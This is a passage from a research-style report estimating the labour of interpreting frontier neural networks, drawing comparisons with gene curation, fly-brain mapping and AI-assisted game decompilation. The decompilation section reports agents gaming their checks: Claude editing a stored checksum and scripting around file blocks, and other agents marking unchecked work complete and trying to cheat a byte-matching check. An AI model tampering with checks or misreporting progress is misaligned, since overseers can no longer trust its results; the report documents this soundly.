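Reuse should be easiest when a new model inherits its predecessor's weights. Li looked for inheritance by comparing wrong answers to obscure questions, because models that share weights often make the same mistake and separately trained ones almost never do. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer to 56 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The share was under 10 percent between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 and at each later step up to GPT-5.4, which suggests that OpenAI retrained the model each time. DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2, by contrast, seem to build on V3. Some of these comparisons are only suggestive because they involve just a handful of questions. Retrained models may still share many features, since two training runs are most likely to differ on obscure facts.

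Reusing old labels saves less work when the new model is larger, even if every label carries over. If the number of features grows in proportion to parameters, labels from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 would cover only about 36 percent of K3's features. If confirming an old label takes one minute and writing a new one takes ten, the base case would then fall from 930 person-years to 630. If the new model were the same size and 90 percent of the labels carried over, the total would fall to about 180 person-years. These shares and times are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for frontier models.

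Biologists face a similar choice when deciding whether to copy annotations between related genes. Copying is in one respect easier to justify for genes, because they descend from a common ancestor and the similarity of their sequences shows roughly how closely they are related. Two models trained from scratch have no common ancestor and resemble each other because they learned from similar text, much as birds and bats evolved wings separately. Even with common descent, software assigned the wrong function to more than 60 percent of the enzymes in one superfamily.

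Researchers can check copied labels much more easily in networks, by running both models on the same text and seeing whether the two features activate together. Without such checks, errors would build up. If 5 percent of the correct labels became wrong at each release, only about 60 percent of those correct at the start would still be right after ten releases. OpenAI recently made ten releases in about 16 months.

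### How far the comparisons with software and genomes hold

Programmers divide their work into functions, and most of these remain separate in the binary, so a reverse engineer can finish one and move on. A network has no such divisions, and the boundaries of its features shift with the choice of dictionary. Each part therefore takes longer to interpret, and people are more likely to have to redo finished work. For the same reason, the exponent of roughly 1 from small programs is probably too low for networks.

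Model developers have the training data and can record every activation on millions of texts, whereas fans who decompile games usually start with little more than the binary. These advantages should reduce the time per part, perhaps to ten minutes for simple features.

The genome comparison is also misleading about the time per part, because BioCyc's nine minutes per gene cover only reading about other people's experiments, whereas people labeling a new model's features would have to run their own. Experiments on networks are quick, which offsets part of this difference, but ten minutes is still more likely to be too low than too high for a tested label.

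Genomes also have many more people studying them. Laboratories around the world work on *E. coli* and can use each other's findings. Only a developer's staff and chosen partners can examine the internals of a closed model, so fewer people are available to do the same amount of work. Open models such as K3 are more like genomes in this respect.

The largest difference is how long an explanation stays useful. A human gene that a curator described in the 1980s is still essentially the same gene, and a 1990s game doesn't change while fans work on it. Curators have been adding entries to Swiss-Prot for 40 years. The 930 person-years in the base case would require a staff of 23 over 40 years, but 3,700 if the work had to be finished in the three months before a developer replaced the model.

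## What has crowdsourcing added, and where did it stall?

Labelling a frontier model's features within three months would take about 3,700 people, far more than now work on interpretability. Volunteers are one possible way to fill the gap. Biologists began recruiting them for gene databases before Wikipedia existed, and neuroscientists later did the same to map a fruit fly's brain.

### Asking biologists to curate

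Most open invitations to contribute failed. *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* (Karp, 2016) collected the cases as evidence against replacing professional curators. The Genome Sequence Database built a tool for outside scientists to submit annotations, but few did. SGD, a database for baker's yeast, built a similar tool after researchers at a conference encouraged the idea, then withdrew it because hardly anyone used it. Karp's own databases, EcoCyc and MetaCyc, asked authors only to review what curators had already written about their papers, and stopped because hardly any took part.

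EcoliWiki asked *E. coli* researchers to write about the bacterium's genes, and its director promoted it repeatedly at conferences. Between 2007 and 2010, an average of 46 people a year made 583 page updates, but between 2013 and 2015, that fell to ten people a year making 76. The Gene Wiki, which uses Wikipedia pages for human genes, attracted 6,830 editors who wrote 1.42 million words. But they wrote ordinary prose, and a gene database needs standard terms that software can search and compare.

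Databases had more success when they wrote to researchers who had just published papers. FlyBase, the fruit-fly database, emails authors to ask which genes they studied and what kinds of data they reported. About 44 percent responded, which saved curators two to three months of work a year. In 2015, 87 authors sent the thale cress database TAIR 2,686 annotations from 98 papers.

Karp thought this approach was promising but doubted it would save money. Authors' time also costs money, and every author would have to learn the naming rules, vocabularies and software that a professional curator learns once. Some biologists with PhDs never became good curators even after long training. Authors would also be likely to copy mistakes from their own papers into the database, whereas a curator might notice them.

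PomBase, the fission yeast database, has since tested these doubts over many years. It has two curators and one developer. It asks authors to use an online tool to list the genes in their paper and choose standard terms for what they found, and a curator then checks the result. *Community curation in PomBase* (Lock, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of authors who responded rose from 18 percent in 2013 to 50 percent in 2019. *PomBase in 2026* (Carme, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) reports that 57 percent were accepting the request by December 2025.

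Lock and colleagues credit many small changes for author participation in PomBase. PomBase hid nearly 15,000 irrelevant terms from a vocabulary of more than 40,000. It addressed authors by name and wrote to them within days of their paper appearing, since they responded most often in the first three months. Some authors curated their papers only after the fourth or fifth reminder. Participation also jumped after 2017, when the website began showing new entries within about a week instead of updating once a quarter.

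The curators often added to what authors submitted but rarely had to change it. This weakens Karp's objection about quality, at least for a close-knit field of about 2,000 researchers, although the evidence comes from PomBase's own staff.

The volume of work is less encouraging. Authors have contributed about a quarter of the 109,318 annotations that PomBase has gathered from small-scale experiments since 2012. Their share of each year's new annotations rose from 14 percent in 2015 to 45 percent in 2025 because the staff's annual output fell from 11,281 to 2,336, a drop that Carme and colleagues attribute to reduced funding. The authors' own output hardly changed, from 1,864 to 1,882. Karp had written that he knew of no case in which scientists rescued a database by volunteering to curate it after a funding cut. PomBase's authors have kept new papers from piling up, but they have not made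 up for the drop in the staff's work.

Volunteers have done better at correcting where genes begin and end. VEuPathDB's *Ensembl Fungi, JGI and FungiDB* describes how nearly 50 people in several countries revised every gene of the grey mould fungus *Botrytis cinerea* in about six months. The organisers typically gave each person a list of genes or a stretch of chromosome. The editing software displayed each predicted gene beside the evidence, so annotators could see where the two differed. Project leader Jan van Kan annotated several thousand genes and found most cases obvious. But in a trial for a similar project on a wheat fungus, different people made different decisions about similar genes, and one of the scientists involved called for detailed common guidelines.

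### Mapping a fly's brain

FlyWire, a project that neuroscientists at Princeton University started in 2019, is the largest success of this kind. It began with electron microscope images of thin slices of a fruit fly's brain. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, but it sometimes cut one neuron into pieces or fused two together. People looked at the resulting three-dimensional shapes and split or joined them, a job called proofreading.

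The finished map contains 139,255 neurons and about 54.5 million of the connections between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) estimates the labour from a sample of timed tasks. People made 3,013,513 edits at an average of 79 seconds each, or about 66,000 hours in total. That is 33 person-years at 2,000 hours a year, or 37 at the 1,800 hours used here. The average is 28 minutes per neuron, although The Transmitter gives an earlier figure of about 19. A neuroscientist on the project told Fortune (2023) that tracing every neuron by hand would have taken roughly 2,000 person-years.

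Hundreds of people from more than 50 laboratories took part in FlyWire, but a much smaller group did most of the work. When the project reached 100,000 neurons, 201 users had made more than 100 edits, and 138 of them had made more than 1,000. Fly researchers mostly corrected the neurons they were studying. Professional proofreaders did most of the rest. They included staff at Princeton and Cambridge and at two companies, SixEleven in the Philippines and ariadne.ai in Switzerland.

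FlyWire's volunteers were few and unusually committed. The project invited the top 100 players of Eyewire, an earlier online game where the public traced neurons. Seventeen of the volunteers qualified to edit the real map, and in their first year they proofread 16,316 neurons, according to FlyWire (2023). That is 960 neurons each, and together 12 percent of the final total. At 28 minutes per neuron, each volunteer would have averaged about nine hours a week. The true figure is probably lower, because they worked largely in the fly's visual system, where neurons are shorter. One volunteer, Krzysztof Kruk, also wrote add-ons that made the editing software easier to use.

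The results were accurate but incomplete. When experts proofread 826 randomly chosen neurons again, the original versions scored 99.2 percent against the new ones by volume. But proofreaders concentrated on each neuron's main branches and left many small twigs detached, so only 45 percent of the receiving ends of connections have been linked to an identified neuron. Raising this to 50 percent would require proofreading over 700,000 more fragments.

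Proofreading is a poor guide to interpreting a network, because FlyWire's 37 person-years went into mapping connections, which a network's weights already list. Sorting the neurons into types is closer to labelling features, and volunteers helped with that too. *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system* describes how fly researchers and then volunteers labelled neurons of known types, using a visual guide drawn from the scientific literature. A team at Princeton labelled the remaining cells and discovered new types. Software then compared each cell's connections with those typical of its type, and the result conflicted with the human label for 2 percent of cells. When the team checked a sample of these, the software was usually right, and most of the human errors came from inattention.

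People had more trouble when the list of types was wrong. Expert annotators struggled to sort one group of cells into its three known types, and an analysis of their connections eventually revealed six. Feature labellers face this problem constantly because they have no established list of types.

### What later automation saved

Software can learn from every correction how to handle similar cases. In *Autoproof*, Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 decisions that proofreaders made about whether to join two fragments while mapping a male fly's nervous system. Only a fifth of the proposed joins were correct. The model ranked the proposals, which let people find 90 percent of the correct joins while examining a fifth as many proposals.

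Huang and colleagues also ran the model on about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined. It attached 200,000 of them automatically, with an expected error rate below 3 percent. Doing this by hand would have taken about four person-years. The attachments raised the share of connections with both ends on identified neurons by only 1.3 percentage points, and they didn't reduce the hours people worked, because the project had not planned to examine those fragments.

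The finished male map has over 166,000 neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it in *A connectomics milestone* and wrote that mapping a fly's brain still takes years of human effort. But the effort per neuron has fallen a lot. An earlier map of part of a fly's brain took 50 person-years for about 20,000 largely complete neurons, while FlyWire took fewer person-years for seven times as many. Some of the difference comes from the many small visual neurons in FlyWire's total.

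*Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer project on the mouse retina in which people still had to proofread cells, completing more than 25,000 in 12 months. The simplest type of cell usually needed no edits and took two minutes to check, while the most widely branching type took 41 minutes. Volunteers were again a small minority of the workforce, with 11 working alongside 28 researchers and 72 paid specialists.

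Software may soon take over more of this proofreading. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) assembled 716,485 expert decisions from maps of mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains and used them to train a model that proofreads with human-level accuracy.

### Why some projects kept their contributors

| Project | Contributors | Output | Output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EcoliWiki, 2007–2010 | 46 a year | 583 page updates a year | 13 |
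| EcoliWiki, 2013–2015 | 10 a year | 76 page updates a year | 8 |
| Gene Wiki | 6,830 | 1.42 million words | 208 words |
| TAIR, 2015 | 87 | 2,686 annotations | 31 |
| FlyWire volunteers, first year | 17 | 16,316 neurons | 960 |

The units differ too much for an exact comparison, but the size of a crowd is clearly a poor predictor of its output. The productive projects gave people a specific, limited task. A FlyWire volunteer could press a button to receive a cell to proofread, and a PomBase author receives a link to one paper. EcoliWiki left contributors to decide what to write.

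Crowdsourcing also works better when mistakes are easy to see. Two neurons fused at a single point look wrong even to someone who doesn't know what either does. Similarly, volunteers who decompile games can compile their code and see which instructions still differ. But people checking a gene's stated function can't tell from the screen that it is wrong.

Newcomers to FlyWire completed a tutorial, practised on a copy of the map, and passed a test before editing the real one. Karp describes EcoCyc's editing software as nearly impossible to use without significant study, which would rule out most authors. But ease of use isn't enough, since SGD's web form failed even though researchers had encouraged its development.

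Contributors also received credit. Anyone who made at least 100 edits or 10 annotations became a co-author of FlyWire's main paper as part of its consortium, and FlyWire's *Consortium* page lists everyone who made at least one edit. PomBase displays authors' names beside their curation, and some authors have cited that work in grant applications as a way of sharing data.

Finally, professionals checked the work and turned it into something others could use. In the wheat fungus trial, annotators without shared rules diverged, and the Gene Wiki's prose never reached the databases in a usable form. These projects differed in too many ways to tell which condition mattered most. FlyWire's success also depended on paid staff, who did most of the proofreading.

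### Could volunteers label a network's features?

Interpretability has had only small versions of such projects. Distill's invitation to study the neurons of InceptionV1 and Anthropic's offer of unread circuit graphs were both addressed to researchers. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up neurons and features, began in 2023 as a game in which anyone could write an explanation of a neuron. It has since become mainly a research tool, and AI models write most of its labels.

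The best evidence on what untrained people can do comes from the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which paid raters usually chose correctly in an easy version of the task. At that study's cost of $16 per unit, testing ten million features would cost $160 million and produce no labels. Using three raters per feature instead of 30 might reduce the cost to $16 million.

Labelling individual features is easy to divide among volunteers. Each feature comes with its own examples, a person can label one in minutes, and software can score the label. Volunteers could also flag duplicates or choose between rival labels. But a wrong label is harder to spot than a badly traced neuron. If the examples shown are too narrow, ten volunteers might agree on the same wrong label.

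Circuits are harder to divide among volunteers because someone has to make sense of a whole graph at once. Volunteers could label the graph's features beforehand, as they labelled known cell types for FlyWire, but experts would still have to work out the mechanism. It is also hard to see how a crowd could show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism.

Labeling ten million features at ten minutes each, the base case, would take 1.67 million hours. In the total time they spent on FlyWire, its professionals and volunteers could label about 400,000 features, or 4 percent. That work was spread over roughly four years, so in the three months before a developer replaces a model, the same workforce would label about 25,000 features, or 0.25 percent. If each label took only 79 seconds, as long as a FlyWire edit, the full four years of work would cover 30 percent, but 79 seconds is barely enough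 to skim the examples.

The 17 volunteers would label about 46,000 features in a year. Labelling all ten million in three months would take about 14,600 equally dedicated people. Professional review of the labels would then become the bottleneck. At one minute per label, checking them all would take 93 person-years, or about nine months' work for all 122 people at the specialist interpretability organisations. Volunteers could help only with models whose developers publish the weights or at least the features.

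A small crowd could be more useful for training and testing software than for covering a whole model. It would produce 46,000 labels a year, slightly more than the 40,000 decisions Huang and colleagues used to train Autoproof. But those decisions had a right answer, because two fragments either belong to the same neuron or they don't. Feature labels would need several independent readers and tests on new text before anyone could use them as a standard for judging machines.

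## What did AI agents change in reverse engineering?

Reverse engineers first used language models as assistants, asking about one function at a time. The assistants helped novices much more than experts. Later, reverse engineers left agents to work through whole programs for hours without supervision. Agents took over far more of the work than assistants had, largely because software could check the results.

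### Language models as assistants

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Basque, Doria and colleagues measured the effect of AI assistants on reverse engineering. They recruited 24 self-described novices, with an average of two years' experience, and 24 self-described experts, with an average of six. Each person worked on two programs of 26 functions, one with 427 lines of code and the other with 461. For one of the two, chosen at random, participants could use a language model inside their decompiler to summarise functions, suggest names, recognise known algorithms, look for flaws and answer questions. Participants could read the code but not run it, and they spent a total of 109 hours on the task.

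Participants then explained in writing how each program worked and how someone could retrieve a hidden file from it. Two graders scored the explanations from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98 percent of the points. The researchers calculated a rate of understanding by dividing each score by the minutes the participant had spent.

With a model, the novices' rate rose by about 98 percent, from roughly 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute, and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate. The experts' rate rose only slightly, by an amount that could easily be due to chance. With 24 people in each group, the study is too small to show that assisted novices equal experts. But it suggests that a model roughly halved the time novices needed to reach a given level of understanding, while saving little time for experts, on whom difficult projects depend.

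One reason is that experts using a model got through four functions that implement standard algorithms up to 2.4 times faster, but took longer on two functions with custom logic. The models were also better than people at naming functions that implement known algorithms, with 85 percent accuracy against 66. On the other 37 functions, the models scored 57 percent and people 65, a difference that was not statistically significant.

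The models also misled people. Three participants reported a nonexistent security flaw that a model had suggested, and each spent more than three times the average time on that function. But overall, the number of explanations containing any kind of mistake was the same with and without a model, at ten each.

The models also added names, comments and other annotations that may not have helped. Experts who used a model ended up with an average of 84 annotations per program instead of 54, and novices with 67 instead of 41. People who added more annotations by hand tended to understand more, but the models' annotations showed no such link. Basque and colleagues suggest that naming a function forces an analyst to commit to a hypothesis about what it does, and that an automatic name skips this step. Understanding could also lead people to add more annotations, since a function is easier to name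 once they understand it. Still, participants who read a model's summary and then renamed the function themselves tended to understand programs faster.

The ten people who gained the most understanding per minute asked an average of 1.7 questions per function, and the bottom ten asked 3.4. Nine of the top ten usually asked all their questions on their first visit to a function. People who are stuck naturally ask more, so these figures don't show that repeated questions do harm. One expert feared that novices with a model "would reverse a lot of programs without actually understanding what's going on".

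Participants used GPT-4o by default, along with other models of its generation. These models answered questions but didn't carry out long tasks, so the results don't show what later agents can do.

### Snowboard Kids 2

Chris Lewis started decompiling Snowboard Kids 2, a Nintendo 64 game, in September 2024 and wrote about the project as the models improved. At first, people had to direct the agents closely. Lewis wrote in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* that relying solely on an agent "won't get you far". Claude could spot an audio routine in what looked to Lewis like 2,000 lines of noise, but agents made mistakes in simple arithmetic, such as working out where an item sits within a data structure.

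Lewis later put Claude in a loop that needed no supervision. A script estimated how hard each remaining function was, mainly by counting its instructions and branches, and gave Claude the easiest one. Claude wrote C code, compiled it and compared the result with the original. If the code matched, Claude saved it to the project. Otherwise it tried again, and it was supposed to move on if it made no progress after about ten attempts. In *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*, Lewis reported leaving this loop running for more than eight hours at a time and making more progress in three weeks than in the previous three months.

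In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis reports that the loop raised the matched share of the code from around 25 percent to 58 percent before it ran out of easy functions. Lewis then changed the script to pick functions that resembled ones already matched, so that Claude could use the finished code as an example. Claude also tidied its earlier work, because awkward code made a poor example. These changes took the project to about 75 percent before it stalled again in early January 2026, with 157 functions left. Those were a small fraction of the game's few thousand functions, but they apparently held about a quarter of its code.

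Three kinds of function caused most of the trouble. Some were too long, and Claude gave up almost immediately on those with over 1,000 instructions. Others prepared graphics. The original programmers had written these using macros, shorthand that expands into long sequences of code, and the compiler had then rearranged the result until little trace of the macros remained. The third kind did mathematics, such as rotating objects in three dimensions. Lewis knew that one function of only 86 instructions calculated an inverse square root, but neither Lewis nor Claude could reproduce it in months of trying.

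Extra attempts helped only occasionally. One function took 87 attempts, but 85 percent of the successes took 28 or fewer. By mid-February, Lewis and the agents had reduced the number of unmatched functions to 124, and Lewis thought further progress might have to wait for better models.

The project reached 100 percent in May 2026. On the last ten functions, among the hardest in the game, Lewis found OpenAI's Codex 5.5 the most effective model, although Claude had done better earlier. Four volunteers also made major contributions to these functions. In *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled*, Lewis considered the community "more important than any model" because its members answered questions, explained the tools and decompiled functions themselves. Lewis didn't record who or what matched each of the last functions, so it's unclear how far newer models could have got alone.

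A complete match left much of the game unexplained. Many functions still had software-generated names, the data structures needed tidying, and most of the graphics and sound remained undivided blocks of data. Some matches also relied on processor instructions inserted only to make the compiler produce the right bytes. Lewis had warned earlier that agents often wrote code full of confusing jumps and memory calculations, and that such code is hardly better than the original instructions for understanding how a game works.

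Agents can help with this later work too. While using Claude to document the game's cheat codes, Lewis found one that nobody had known about. GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero* describes how Claude found a hidden joke or bonus in a Game Boy Advance game from 2001, where it had gone unnoticed for 25 years. The project had decompiled 51 percent of the game's code at the time.

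### A month of readable but wrong code

Maurice Heumann's project shows how badly agents can go wrong without a definition of success. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of decompiling a popular first-person shooter, which the post doesn't name but Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 (2009). Heumann and several helpers wanted readable C++ code that behaved exactly like the original. They also hoped to fix bugs and make the game run on other systems, but later put this off.

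Four agents worked on the game during the first month. Three decompiled functions, and the fourth reviewed their changes. The agents exchanged messages in a chat channel, where people could also give them instructions. The agents sometimes moved on before finishing a function, and occasionally marked work as complete without checking it properly. Heumann wrote a document setting out the goal, the working methods and what to avoid, and an automatic message every hour prompted the agents to reread it. People spent much of that month refining this set-up.

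The agents decompiled about 80 percent of the game in four weeks. The game started, displayed its main menu and loaded maps, and the code was easy to read. Heumann took this as a sign of quality, but much of the code was wrong. The agents had misidentified data types and functions' inputs and outputs. They had invented some logic and removed other logic they considered unnecessary. In one case, they replaced simple memory reads with table lookups that were orders of magnitude slower.

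The reviewing agent missed these problems because nobody had defined what counted as correct. It could compare the new code with the original game, but the project also aimed to modernise the game, so some differences were legitimate. When a worker agent left a comment justifying a change, the reviewer tended to accept the explanation without checking the original.

Heumann then added an automatic check, called the Oracle, that showed the agents whether each reconstructed function matched the original. Tom's Hardware describes it as a byte-for-byte comparison and reports that the agents at first tried to cheat it. By October 2026, 99 percent of the functions were present and 83 percent matched exactly. The 16 percent that were present but did not match exactly may include code that works correctly but compiles differently, as well as incorrect code.

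Heumann also said the game was fully playable, but the match rate is better evidence, because the faulty version from the first month had loaded maps too. The project used an estimated 600 to 700 billion tokens. Heumann put the cost at about €1,200 with subscriptions, or $200,000 to $250,000 without them, presumably at per-token developer prices.

### What an automatic check can and can't do

Byte matching suits agents because an agent can be wrong 86 times and right on the 87th without anyone having to read the failures. In the labour equation, *c*, the hours a person needs to check one machine explanation, falls almost to zero. This is true only for checking whether the code reproduces the original, because a person still has to judge whether its names and comments are accurate.

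The check works only if agents can't alter it. When Claude couldn't match one function in Snowboard Kids 2, it changed the stored checksum, a short code computed from the original game and used for comparison. Lewis had to undo all the work done after that, then blocked changes to the checksum and several other shortcuts. Claude still sometimes got around the blocks, for example by writing a script to edit a file it wasn't allowed to edit.

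Near matches can also mislead agents, because a function that scores 99 percent can be further from the right answer than one that scores 95. Lewis tried combining Claude with a permuter, a program that makes many small random changes to code and keeps those that bring it closer to the original. Some changes raised the score by deleting a function call that the original contained. Claude then built on these mistakes, and Lewis eventually removed the permuter.

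When an exact match isn't possible, people can test behaviour instead. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives an agent a program's documentation and lets it run the program but not read its code. The agent has six hours to write a new version that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the video processor FFmpeg and the database SQLite. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, the four leading agents that the original researchers analysed spent 23 to 34 percent of their actions experimenting with the program.

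An agent solves a ProgramBench task only if its version passes every test. But an AI agent wrote the tests, and a program can pass them all yet behave differently on an input they don't cover. Byte matching avoids this problem because identical instructions behave identically on every input, but it has no equivalent in interpretability.

### How good are the newest models?

SRE-Bench tests whether agents can work out what an unfamiliar program does. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) reports that building the benchmark took more than 5,000 hours of expert work. The evaluation company and its academic partners wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging nearly 17,000 lines, so that no model could have seen the code during training. They compiled these into 262 versions, many with protections that make the code harder to analyse, and gave each version six tasks that software can grade.

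OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 88.0 percent of tasks in a single attempt and 99.2 percent within four. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9 and 68.7 percent. Vals AI's September 2026 results don't include Astra, but they cover two of the older models OpenAI tested. The table compares the percentages. The overall figures for Vals AI are estimates from its results for each type of program.

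| Model | OpenAI, one attempt | Vals AI, individual tasks | Vals AI, all six tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9 | About 60 | About 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5 | About 31 | About 12 |

The two measures are easy to confuse. Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (2026) takes OpenAI's figures to mean that Astra fully solved 88 percent of the programs. OpenAI refers only to "tasks", Vals AI's word for the six individual items. OpenAI's score for Sol is close to Vals AI's figure for individual tasks, but its score for Opus 5 is close to Vals AI's figure for complete solutions. Neither measure fits both models, so the two organisations must also have run the tests differently. For instance, OpenAI reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, and Vals AI gives zero for runs that an agent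 failed to complete.

The improvement from Sol to Astra is more certain, provided OpenAI tested both the same way. Sol failed 44 percent of tasks on its first attempt, while Astra failed 12 percent.

Results also varied widely by program. Sol fully solved 66 percent of the programs that communicate over a network and none of the games, though it completed an average of 3.5 of the six tasks on each game. Protections roughly halved the success rates. Agents did best on C programs and worst on Rust programs, and did much better when the binary still contained the original names. Snowboard Kids 2 was a C program for which Lewis had community tools and thousands of finished functions to use as examples, so agents could succeed there and still struggle with a protected game they had never seen.

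Benchmark attempts cost up to $137 each in Vals AI's published runs. The experts in the RE-Mind experiment took 57 minutes to work through 207 lines. At that pace, a 17,000-line program would take about 78 hours, although answering six questions would rarely require reading all of it. An agent can therefore replace days of expert reading for perhaps the price of an hour or two of an expert's time. But the answers alone don't teach people how the program works. Whether they learn that depends on what the agent writes down and how much of it they read.

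### How much human labour did agents save?

AI-assisted decompilation spread quickly in 2026. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* mentions GoldenEye, Halo, Photoshop and software from bank mainframes. None of the projects described here reported how many hours people worked before and after it adopted agents, so any estimate of the time saved is rough.

Lewis got more done in three weeks with the loop than in the previous three months, which implies at least a fourfold increase in pace. The labour saved per function could be larger, because Claude worked while Lewis did other things, or smaller, because Lewis also had to build the tools. The increase applied to the easier functions. The labour equation gives a fourfold saving if machines do three quarters of the work (*a* = 0.75), checking takes no time, and every part is equally difficult. If each part of the remaining quarter takes twice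 as long as the other parts, the saving falls to 2.5-fold. Newer models then helped with that last quarter, which raised the saving by an unknown amount.

Heumann names three helpers. Four people working full-time for three months would have put in one person-year, and they probably did much less, though other members of the community also helped. Without agents, one person spent two thirds of a person-year on Diablo, and dozens of people worked on GoldenEye 007 for more than nine years. A 2009 shooter is presumably much larger than either, so agents could easily have cut the labour tenfold. The comparison is uncertain because the project has not matched every function and neither Heumann's account nor the news report gives the size of the game's code.

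People still built the tools, defined what counted as correct, found errors in code that had looked good, and worked on functions the agents had failed to solve. Lewis expected human work to shift from writing code to cleaning up and documenting what agents produce. This remaining work limits how much time agents can save overall, because research and documentation can take longer than decompilation, as they did for ReC98. Saving more time depends on whether agents can also explain the code and how much of their explanation people have to check.

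### The earlier work that agents rely on

Agents also benefited from work that these estimates leave out. Lewis said the project would not exist without patient people on Discord and tools built by others who decompile games, including programs for splitting up a game's data and comparing instructions. Heumann's agents used IDA Pro, a commercial decompiler. In nearly all their attempts at SRE-Bench, agents of every ability used existing tools to convert binaries into readable code.

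Some of this shared support is already gone. The website decomp.dev, where Lewis tracked the progress of Snowboard Kids 2, closed in October 2026.

AI can now also write some of these tools. *Kuna* (Basque, 2026) introduced a decompiler for which a language model wrote nearly every line of code. On one measure, Kuna perfectly recovered the structure of loops and conditions in C programs 44.4 percent of the time, close to IDA Pro's 45.7 percent. The model improved Kuna by using examples on which IDA Pro did better and finding ways to produce similar results through trial and error.

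Basque spent a PhD helping to develop angr, another decompiler. Over a summer, the language model reimplemented in Kuna more than 20 angr features that had taken researchers years to design. The model also started from Ghidra, the US National Security Agency's decompiler. Basque says Kuna was possible only because scientists and engineers had spent decades improving decompilers.

Much of that labour needs doing only once, because a finished decompiler works on programs of any size, so the labour for each new program looks small. In a field with less mature tools, people would have to do more of this groundwork before agents could save them as much time.

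## How much of the interpreting can AI do?

AI agents could decompile whole games because they could check their work byte for byte against the original. There is no equivalent check for interpretations of neural networks, so how much AI can take over depends on the task. Software now does most of the work of finding the parts of a network that matter for a behaviour and labelling them. Explaining how those parts interact and choosing what to investigate are harder to hand over to AI.

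### Finding the relevant parts

Researchers who traced circuits by hand replaced the signal from one component at a time and measured how the output changed. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated this procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with every connection between a model's components. A researcher supplies prompts that bring out a behaviour, similar prompts that don't, and a threshold. Working backwards from the output, ACDC replaces the signal on each connection in turn with the signal from the contrasting prompt, and deletes the connection if the output changes by less than the threshold. The remaining connections form the circuit.

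In one test, ACDC looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Testing connections one by one is slow in a large model. A faster method, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once:

effect ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · ∂*L*/∂*e*

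Here *e* is the signal on the original prompt, *e*′ is the signal on the contrasting prompt, and *L* is a measure of the behaviour. The last term is the sensitivity of *L* to small changes in the signal, and a single backward pass computes it for every connection. The estimate is poor when a large change in the signal has a very different effect from a small one. A later version reduces this error by averaging the sensitivity at several points between *e* and *e*′.

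People still choose the behaviour, write the pairs of prompts and set the threshold. These choices affect the result, since a looser threshold produces a larger circuit and a different contrast can produce a different one. But this work has to be done once per behaviour, however many connections the model has. Explaining what the located components do is still largely manual, according to Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*

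### How a language model labels a feature

The standard way to automate labelling comes from a 2023 OpenAI study, *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method works in four steps:

1. Software runs the model on a large collection of text and saves the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. It records the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
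2. A language model reads several of these passages and writes a short label for what they have in common.
3. A second language model, the simulator, sees the label and other passages but not the real activations. It predicts the activation at each token.
4. Software calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which becomes the label's score.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly as the real activations do, and a score near 0 means that the label doesn't help predict them. Suppose a neuron responds to any date, but its label is "days of the week". The simulator will predict high activity at "Monday" and none at "3 May", so the score will fall if the test passages contain dates like "3 May". If the only dates in the passages are days of the week, the score can stay high, which is one of several ways a bad label can score well.

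Just over 1,000 of the neurons, or about 0.3 percent, received a label that scored at least 0.8. Most labels scored poorly, but so did those that human contractors wrote. Many of the neurons probably had no single meaning that would fit in a short phrase. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that even the highest-scoring labels had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal influence on the concepts named in their labels.

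Researchers have since moved from neurons to features, which more often have one meaning, and have made scoring cheaper. In one common test, a language model reads whole passages and picks out those that should activate the feature, so it gives one answer per passage instead of one per token. The research group EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

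At those prices, labelling ten million features would cost between $9,000 and $57,000. Doing it by hand would take 930 person-years and cost about $230 million, at Shah's figure of $250,000 per person-year. EleutherAI also found that the machines' labels resembled people's. Human labellers looking at the same examples would therefore add little, and people would be more useful testing whether the labels are right.

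The cost of labelling a frontier model's features depends on whether a cheaper model can do it. GPT-4 was far more capable than the model it labelled, but no model is that far ahead of a frontier model. In the November 2026 forum post *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways. This is plausible for everyday concepts, but less so for concepts that only the stronger model has learned.

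### Translating activations into sentences

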